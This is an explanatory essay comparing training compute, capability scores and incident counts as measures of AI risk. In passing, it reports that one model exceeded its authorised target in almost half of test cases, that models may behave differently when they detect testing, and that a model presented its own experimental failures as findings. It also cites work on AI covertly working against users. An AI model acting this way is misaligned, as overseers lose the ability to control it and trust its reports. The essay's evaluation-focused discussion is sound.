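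Distillation causes a different kind of undercount. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a smaller "student" to imitate its outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. A rule that counts only the student's training run would miss most of the compute behind its abilities. New York's law covers models distilled from those above its threshold, but California's does not mention distillation.

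Other gains need no training. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a model access to files, programs and databases, which makes it much better at programming without changing its parameters. A company can also get better answers by having a model try a problem many times and keeping the best result, or by letting it reason for longer before it replies. Ansari gives the example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that uses a lot of compute to answer.

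Connecting a trained model to a database can make it more capable, but nobody can make a tonne of carbon dioxide already in the air trap ten times as much heat.

### Algorithmic progress

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute, through better model designs, cleaner data and better-tuned training. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

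The range is so wide partly because of how researchers make the estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed models on a single capability scale, and then assumed:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k describes how much capability a developer gains by multiplying compute, and b describes the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes within the same family gives an estimate of k, since those models share methods and data. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

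Because k is in the exponent, a modest error in it has a large effect. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold fall each year, and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold fall. Accounting for all the uncertainty, Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combined one estimate for running models with three for training them and got about 2.5-fold a year, but noted that existing estimates still differed by an order of magnitude.

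Algorithmic efficiency may not improve at a single rate. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by removing the period's improvements one at a time from small models. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. Adding other studies' estimates for the improvements they could not test brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

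Gundlach and colleagues then looked for improvements whose benefit grows with scale, and found a large one in the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Compared with its main predecessor, the LSTM, a transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The advantage grows to about 350-fold when extended to the amount of compute developers used in 2023. A better balance between parameters and data, which also matters more at large scale, adds a factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the progress they could reconstruct. That progress totaled about 3,400-fold, still well short of 22,000.

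This result is a long extrapolation from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, and the study ends in 2023, before reasoning training. But if it is right, a developer with little compute has gained much less from a decade of research than the headline figures imply. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern models appears to gain 63 percent in efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM, but nothing beyond its initial advantage when compared with an ordinary transformer.

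### If carbon behaved like compute

Suppose a capability needs 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute today, or about $7 million of chip time at Heim and Koessler's price. The table shows what it would need in three years at the low and high ends of Barnett's range and at Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Total fall over three years | Compute needed after three years | Cost at the same chip prices |
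|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27-fold | About 4 × 10²³ FLOP | $260,000 |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | About 5 × 10²² FLOP | $32,000 |
| 60-fold | 216,000-fold | About 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | $32 |

At the high rate, one A100 chip at full speed could do in about two days what had recently taken a large cluster. That is hard to believe, and the work of Gundlach and colleagues gives a reason to doubt it. If much of algorithmic progress appears only at large scale, the fastest rates do not extend to a single chip. Even the low rate is a problem for a fixed threshold. After three years at that rate, a model with the capability that the EU's threshold was meant to catch could be trained with 4 percent of the threshold compute.

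If carbon dioxide behaved like training compute, a tonne emitted three years from now would warm the planet between 27 and 216,000 times as much as a tonne emitted today. Warming per tonne actually stays nearly constant for decades, so governments can agree on a carbon budget and leave it in place. A compute budget would need a new conversion factor every year, and experts' estimates of it would differ 20-fold. Tradable compute permits would have the same problem.

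Cohere For AI's *The Limits of Thresholds* recommends that regulators update their thresholds, but there are good reasons to move a threshold in either direction. It has to fall to keep covering models with the same capability, but rise with the size of the largest training runs to keep covering only the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues favour the second approach, and advised the EU to move to 10²⁶ FLOP, aim for the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review the threshold twice a year. One of their options is to set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, that threshold rises 64-fold in three years, while one that tracks a fixed capability falls at least 27-fold on Barnett's range. Two regulators who started from the same threshold but took different approaches would then be more than 1,700-fold apart.

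I think the choice between them comes down to what one expects from society.

It makes sense to lower a compute threshold over time if a capability stays as dangerous as it was when it first appeared, and to raise it if people have learned to defend themselves by the time the capability takes little compute to develop.

### From capability to harm

Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out who uses a model and how well other people can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler add a third factor, whether a given capability helps attackers more than defenders. All of these can change while a model's training compute stays the same. For example, the risk rises if thieves steal the model or a company removes its safeguards.

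Training compute also doesn't reflect how many people use a model. A model used by ten researchers can have the same training compute as one used by a billion people. Emissions don't have this problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide in the air warms the planet whether or not anyone uses it.

Greater capability can reduce some kinds of harm. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, and a more robust one is harder to trick. But people also trust more capable models with more important work. Heim and Koessler say there is not enough evidence to tell which effect is larger.

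The kind of training also matters, and the thresholds reflect this. Under the revoked US order, a model trained mainly on biological sequence data reached the threshold with a thousandth of the compute that other models needed. Under the Treasury rule, it needs a tenth. In effect, officials treated an operation on biological data as 1,000 times as worrying as any other operation in the order and 10 times as worrying in the rule, and no physical measurement could show which ratio was closer to the truth.

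Some harms have little to do with compute. A small program that screens job applicants can discriminate against thousands of them. Colorado's legislators passed a law in 2024 that covers systems that help make important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a compute threshold that year, partly on the grounds that small, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones.

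### Choosing which models to examine

Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, propose using training compute as an initial filter because it is easy to measure. It would determine which models to examine closely, not how dangerous they are. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins some ecological assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site in detail only if it does. The EU requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a platform with 44 million can also cause harm.

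A compute threshold used as a filter can be much cruder than a unit of risk. Most dangerous models must fall above the line, but a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP need not be twice as dangerous as one trained with 10²⁵. If a harmless model crosses the line, its developer has to do some extra paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model below the line is the more serious error, and distillation, reasoning training and specialised biological data all make it more likely. The EU's power to add models below its threshold and New York's clause on distillation are meant to catch such models, but they work only if someone notices the model by some means other than its compute.

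Epoch AI describes what a count of training compute misses, but still expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute. It also warns that if the operations regulators count make up a shrinking share of what produces capability, the count could become a poor guide even to which models are at the frontier. For now, the argument for using compute as a filter seems sound for general-purpose models from the largest developers, and much weaker for everything else.

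The usefulness of a compute threshold also depends on whether a second test follows it. Barnett considers a proposed international agreement that would prohibit training runs above a threshold. Under such a ban, nobody tests the models below the line, so no later check corrects a badly set threshold, and continued algorithmic progress would force governments to monitor smaller and smaller clusters of chips. Heim and Koessler's arrangement tolerates more error in the threshold because a developer whose model crosses it has to test what the model can do, and the results determine which safeguards it needs.

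## Capability scores as a measure between cause and outcome

After a model crosses a compute threshold, someone still has to find out whether it is dangerous. The main method is a capability evaluation, which usually produces a score, such as the percentage of tasks the model completes.

### How a score comes about

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a model repairs faulty software. She collects 200 programs, each with a known bug. She decides on the setup, including the instructions, the tools the model can use, how long it can think and how many attempts it gets at each program. Then she grades the results by running each repaired program to see if it works.

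All of these decisions affect the score. If the model has a 20 percent chance of fixing a bug on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

The tester could report 20 percent or 67 percent for the same model. The better figure depends on the harm she is worried about. A hacker can fail four times and still break in on the fifth attempt, whereas a nurse who asks a model about a drug dose will probably ask once.

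Grading takes little time when a computer can do it, as with a sum or a program, and much longer when a person has to read a 40-page report. Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks given to many models, therefore consist of tasks that a computer can grade. Scores don't always run from 0 to 100. A model that guesses gets about 25 percent on a four-option test, and a perfect model scores below 100 percent if the answer key contains mistakes. Luck also typically moves a score of 50 percent on 200 tasks by about 3.5 points in either direction.

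### Merging many tests into one scale

Each benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who assume that a model's score depends on how far its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

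expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a percentage between 0 and 100. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent and a model one unit below scores 27 percent. The slope is steeper for benchmarks whose tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can do one can probably do most of them.

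This formula makes it possible to compare models that have never been run on the same benchmark. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | Not tested |
| Model Y | Not tested | 50% |
| Model Z | 50% | 27% |

Z's capability equals the difficulty of benchmark 1, and X's is one unit higher. Y's capability equals the difficulty of benchmark 2, and Z's is one unit lower. X and Y are therefore equally capable, both one unit above Z, although X's score on benchmark 1 looks much better than Y's score on benchmark 2.

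Ho and colleagues did the same for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that most closely reproduced 1,324 actual scores. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models had too little overlap with the rest.

Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale's zero point and unit size by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. As with degrees Celsius, it makes sense to say that one model is 20 points above another, but not that it is 15 percent more capable.

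The table shows the models that set new records in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

GPT-6 Astra then reached 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

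A single number can summarize a model's capabilities fairly well, because models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI measured this with a rank correlation, which equals 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, and it was only a little lower for pairs from different fields (0.68) than for pairs from the same field (0.79). The index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, though the lowest was 0.46.

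These figures make the index look somewhat better than it is. The index is built from the same benchmarks it is compared with, so it is bound to correlate with them. Many of the comparisons also span several years of models, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. Tests are less likely to agree on how to rank models released within a few months of each other, which is the comparison a regulator would usually care about.

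### Limiting the pace of capability growth

Some people want governments to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Such a limit needs a measure of capability. Training compute is a poor measure because capability can rise a lot with little extra compute.

The percentage score on a single benchmark doesn't measure progress reliably either. With a slope of 1, a one-unit gain in capability raises the score from 50 to 73 percent if the model starts level with the benchmark's difficulty, but only from 98.2 to 99.3 percent if it starts four units above. In the second case, a regulator watching that benchmark would conclude that progress had almost stopped.

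A limit is easy to write on a scale like the ECI. For example, a government could say that the best model may gain no more than 10 points a year. The industry would have exceeded that annual limit between June and November 2026, when the record score rose by 11.5 points.

Enforcing the rule over short periods would be much harder. Ten points a year is 2.5 points a quarter, and the 90 percent range for Claude Fable 5 alone is 6.4 points wide. Some of that error cancels out when two models have taken the same tests. Scores also change after publication as new results come in. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 161.1 in Epoch AI's summer table to 162 in Lee's later comparison, which is about a month's growth under the rule.

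Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their method would detect a doubling in the pace of progress. With moderate noise, it took two to three months when progress sped up across all the models. But it also falsely detected a speedup in 38 percent of the simulations in which nothing had changed. The method is therefore reliable enough for deciding when to look more closely, but not for fining a company.

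When applied to real models, the method showed that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in spring 2024, just below the threshold of 2 set for flagging an acceleration.

The answer also depends on which tests go into the scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures by fitting curves to early results and checking how well each curve predicted later ones. Progress had clearly sped up on three of them: the ECI, the length of task that models can complete, and an index of mathematics tests. On these three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models.

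The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on that kind of task. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, whether a regulator ordered a slowdown might have depended on whether it used WeirdML or one of the first three measures.

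A limit would also need to cover unreleased models, since a company can use a model for its own research without selling it. Outsiders can test those models only with the company's cooperation. OpenAI already has an in-house version of the index. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it among the contents of the company's safety report on its November models.

### Why scores are a better guide than compute

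A test of the finished model captures gains from distillation or reasoning training that a count of operations misses, as long as those methods improve performance on the tested tasks. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7 on the index and GPT-4o scores about 129, although their training compute was similar.

For the same reason, a threshold based on capability doesn't go out of date as fast as one based on compute. If a model that scores 160 points can help a criminal in 2026, one with the same score can probably still do so in 2029, even if training it takes a thousandth of the compute by then. The regulator would have to revisit the threshold only when people's defences changed.

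Capability scores are available later than compute figures, but still early enough for a company with worrying results to add safeguards, offer the model only to selected customers or not release it. Outsiders with access to a model can also repeat a test to check the company's score, whereas hardly anyone could afford to repeat the training run.

### The same model with a different setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and people can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives the model's results for two setups and several levels of reasoning effort.

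| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | With adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The model's parameters are the same throughout the table. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep as it plays. The adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, so the model doesn't have to work things out again. The test also cost less at higher effort, because the model needed fewer moves.

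GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 100 percent with the adapter. The new model beat the old one by about 8 points on the standard setup, while the adapter raised the old model's score at maximum effort by 36 points.

ARC Prize has good reason to report both figures. The standard setup is fairer for ranking models, because every model gets the same help. For judging risk, the higher figure is the better guide, since customers can build their own adapters and so can criminals. Even the higher figure is a minimum, because somebody may find a better setup a month after release. (For a model that has already reached 100 percent, this matters only on harder tests.)

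These differences also affect the index. Epoch AI uses consistent setups for the tests it runs itself, but many of the index's scores come from other organisations, which generally don't use the same setup for every model.

### When a test runs out

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Researchers call this saturation. Tier 4 can still identify models that are weaker than GPT-6 Astra at mathematics, but it has little room left to measure stronger ones.

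The research organisation METR tests models on long tasks to measure their time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. These tests have also reached their limit, at around 16 hours, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

A rough calculation shows how far behind these tests may be. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale predicts time horizons well, and by their formula a time horizon of 16 hours corresponds to about 161 on the index. The same formula gives Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, a time horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks. This is an extrapolation and could be badly wrong. To check it, METR would need tasks that each take a skilled person weeks, and would have to pay skilled people to do them to find out how long they take.

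The index outlasts any single benchmark, because Epoch AI can keep adding harder ones as long as some models have been tested on both the old and new ones. But the top of the scale always depends on the newest benchmarks, which have the fewest useful results. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard these are. If every model scores close to zero, the data can't distinguish a very hard benchmark from an impossible one.

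The ranges have also widened at the top, from 2.3 points for GPT-5.1 to 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. This is partly because GPT-5's score is defined as 150, so models that score near it have narrow ranges. Saturation may also contribute.

### Equal scores, unequal work

Even when the tests are hard enough, an overall score can hide important differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But when Lee calculated separate scores by subject, GPT-6 Astra had 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Someone worried about AI-written malware would therefore have ranked Fable 5.1 higher.

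*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with different tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on the paper's benchmark, which covers eleven fields from chip design to biology, but did badly at software engineering.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. People graded the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague, with 100 percent meaning that Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

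Most people would send back work that met two-thirds of the requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A benchmark that checked only whether the experiment ran would have missed the mistake.

In November, Hong tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on the hand-graded tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor had also scored 65 percent a month earlier. If the two rounds were comparable, OpenAI's new model scored higher than its predecessor on the index but was no better at Epoch AI's work.

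These few tasks come from one research organisation, and none is dangerous. Epoch AI also dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could do it well, which lowers the models' average. Still, a 17-point gap between two models with the same index score is large, and it suggests that the index distinguishes a 2024 model from a 2026 one much better than it ranks the current leaders.

Whether the index overstates or understates danger depends on the crime. A plan to build a weapon has to be right at every step, so the index may overstate how useful a model is for this if the model makes careless mistakes in long projects. A fraudster can use work that an editor would reject, so the index may understate the danger of fraud.

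### What people and safeguards add

A capability score measures what a model can do when a tester asks it to, not what it tends to do. Similarly, a test of whether people can drive through a red light would be of little use to an insurer, because most people can.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of tendency, which measures how often a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. GPT-6 Astra is the more capable model, so in this respect the risk fell as the capability score rose.

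OpenAI built both the model and the test. A result of zero failures also doesn't show that the true failure rate is zero. If there had been 100 cases, for example, a true rate as high as about 3 percent could still have produced no failures, and that rate would mean 30,000 failures in a million tasks. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

Safeguards create another difference between the score and the risk. Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to a weaker model, so testers had to choose whether to measure the model alone or the product that customers get. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that the weaker model took over on roughly 8 percent of the firm's tasks. The score without safeguards is more relevant if someone steals the model, and the score with safeguards is more relevant if an ordinary customer tries to misuse it.

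Like training compute, a capability score stays the same whoever those customers are and however many of them there are.

### What went wrong in 1,331 incidents involving children

One way to judge how much these omissions matter is to examine what went wrong in actual cases of harm. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have, and recorded the single failure most directly involved in each.

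| What failed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, governance or context | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nudes. Jiao and colleagues classify this as misuse. The app worked as its makers designed it to, and a more accurate model would have made the harm worse.

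At a high school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. This counts as a failure of the model, but the mistake was ordinary and became serious because nobody had to check the image before the police responded.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm. Their examples support this, but they didn't run any benchmarks, so they can't show how the models involved would have scored. The categories are also uncertain. Two people independently classified a sample of incidents, and their agreement on what had failed was 0.67, where 1 is perfect. By the usual convention that is just enough for tentative conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional.

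The low share of incidents caused by model failures could even be a sign that testing works. If developers test their models and fix what they find, they prevent many model failures, and most of the remaining incidents will have other causes. Similarly, few plane crashes today result from wing failures, but engineers still need to test wings.

Better testing might also have caught some of the 779 incidents. Snap added a chatbot called My AI to an app with many young users, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues count this as a failure of context. A tester could have found the problem within a few hours by signing up as a 13-year-old.

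Tests that grade one answer at a time cannot detect the harm in other cases. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Each message in a relationship like that can look acceptable, even though the harm comes from hundreds of them together.

For harms of this kind, a general capability score is a very weak guide to risk. It may be a better guide to harms currently limited by what criminals know how to do. Anyone can use an app to make a cruel picture, but few people could make a biological weapon, so a model that taught others how would remove an important obstacle.

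### Tests aimed at one danger

Many of these objections apply to general scores, and a defender of capability testing can accept them and still argue for testing specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking. A test that closely resembles the harmful act has fewer steps between it and the harm, so it should be more valid than an average over mathematics, programming and common sense.

Developers already use capability scores this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report, has separate evaluations for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model has reached a level of danger it labels "High" or, above that, "Critical".

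Models with similar general scores can differ greatly on a specific task, as a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute shows. GPT-6 Astra is 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol on the index, which would raise a score from 50 percent to about 54 on a benchmark with a slope of 1. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that in the institute's hardest simulated company network, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

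Running such a test can be cheap. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra in the same network was $168, compared with the $17,000 or more that ARC Prize spent on each set of games. Most of the expense comes earlier, when specialists have to build a realistic network or write tasks that only a trained biologist could grade. Kan and colleagues needed 14 specialist firms to produce 206 tasks. The specialists have to start again whenever models master the tasks, which adds to the expense.

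A developer also has to pay for a separate test for each danger, and can only test for dangers that someone has thought of. A general score is useful as a cheap warning, because a sudden 10-point rise is a reason to check what else the model has learned to do.

Tests of specific capabilities don't share a unit, either. To add a hacking score to a biology score, or let a company offset a worse result on one with a better result on the other, a regulator must first decide how many computer break-ins are as bad as an epidemic. Epoch AI's method could put both tests on one scale of difficulty, but equally difficult tasks can differ enormously in the damage they cause.

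A specific test also does not always give much warning. Anyone running the hacking test on each new OpenAI model would have seen no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, and success on every attempt with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Testers can get earlier warning by recording how far into the network a model gets before it fails, or by including easier networks that weaker models can partly solve.

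## Incident counts as an outcome-side measure

An incident count is the number of real events that somebody noticed, connected to AI and wrote down. The count reflects the effects of criminals, careless users and missing safeguards, which compute and capability scores leave out. A hacking test, for example, measures what a model can do to a simulated network.

### Where the counts come from

Most published figures come from two databases built on news reports. Contributors send articles to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors check them. The database counts both alleged harms and near harms involving AI. Its numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026.

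The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software instead. Its monitor groups news articles about the same event, and a language model sorts the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and everything else. The OECD listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026.

The OECD's monitor is about twelve times as large as the AIID, partly because it counts some events more than once. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the first reports can be counted as a second incident. The monitor also picks up articles that discuss a danger without describing a particular event.

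What enters the AIID depends largely on what a few people read. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84 percent of its submissions. One person's curiosity can also change the figures. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes noticing reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, then searching older local news for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. For the same reason, the 37 percent rise in total additions, from 108 in the three months to January (Atherton's February roundup, 2026), doesn't show that harm grew.

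Governments can avoid depending on journalists by requiring companies to report incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had reporting requirements specific to AI. The table also includes an older Californian rule for self-driving cars.

| Rule | Who reports what | Timing | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | In effect since August 2025 | No duty to publish |
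| EU, high-risk systems | Providers report serious incidents to national authorities | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | No duty to publish |
| California, frontier models | Developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in the gravest cases | Anonymised annual summaries |
| New York, frontier models | Developers report similar incidents | From 2027 | No duty to publish |
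| California, self-driving tests | Companies report collisions and yearly mileage | Collisions within ten days | Collisions and mileage |

For now, anyone outside government who wants to count AI incidents has to rely on news reports. The EU's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. CalMatters (2025) reports that nobody can obtain the contents of California developers' incident reports through a public records request. The state's first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

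### How an event becomes a count

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that an event must pass before it appears in a public database. One such event would be a bank's AI model unfairly rejecting loan applicants from certain postcodes.

| Stage | What has to happen | How the bank's case could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | Applicants assume their income was too low |
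| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI caused it | Applicants blame the bank's staff |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | The bank replaces the model and deletes its logs |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | An employee finds the pattern but has signed a confidentiality agreement |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a small local newspaper covers the story, and not in English |
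| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The editors want a single event, and this went on for three years |

The losses compound from stage to stage. If 70 percent of events passed each stage, only 12 percent would pass all six. If a new hotline then raised the share passing the disclosure stage from 70 to 90 percent, the count would rise by 29 percent with no change in harm.

The events missing from incident counts also differ from those included. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched posts on X for cases of AI systems covertly working against their users, notes that professional developers often can't share transcripts because of confidentiality. Less technical users may not realise that what they saw was unusual. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' official filings, adds that news-based databases overrepresent large companies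 from the English-speaking world.

Incident counts rarely include slow harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a gradual loss of creativity and critical thinking, which can't be an incident because it has no date. Jiao and colleagues have the same concern about children who become emotionally dependent on chatbots.

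### Three quantities in one number

A count of reports combines three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm per use × chance of being reported

Suppose that within a year people use a system three times as much, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and journalists become twice as likely to report any harm that occurs.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | × 3 |
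| Harm per use | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | × ½ |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 1,500 | × 1.5 |
| Chance of being reported | 10% | 20% | × 2 |
| Reports | 100 | 300 | × 3 |

A newspaper could accurately print that reported incidents had tripled. But a customer deciding whether to use the system should know that the risk per use has halved, and a hospital that treats the victims needs to prepare for 50 percent more of them. The reports alone are not enough to work out either the risk per use or the change in the number of victims.

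Incident counts don't adjust for how much AI is used, though people often read them as if they were the harm itself. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reported that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer, and cited a 50 percent yearly rise in AIID incidents from 2022 to 2024. During 2024 alone, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 140 million to 300 million, by the figures Mengesha and colleagues use. The rise in incidents is therefore compatible with AI becoming safer per use, although the comparison is crude because the AIID also covers things like face recognition and delivery robots.

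To adjust for media attention, the OECD also shows incidents as a share of all AI news. This share has fallen, but it would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

Differences in incident counts between companies are also hard to interpret. *Whose Risks Count?* linked OpenAI to more incidents than any other company in its sample except Alphabet, Google's owner. That could be because OpenAI's products are more dangerous, because more people use them, or because journalists watch them more closely.

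### A test against mandatory reports

California's self-driving rule lets researchers check a news database against better records, which is rarely possible. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the state's collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AIID.

The AIID lists 75 such incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, drawn from 565 news reports, with none in 57 percent of the months. The comparison with the state's reports starts in January 2019. Abraham and colleagues say it covers 85 months, although January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74. The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports in a month.

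The two series were barely correlated (r = 0.123), so the news count accounted for only about 1.5 percent of the monthly variation in collisions. Late reporting doesn't explain the weak correlation. When Abraham and colleagues shifted one series against the other by up to six months, the correlation never exceeded 0.199, which is too low to distinguish from chance.

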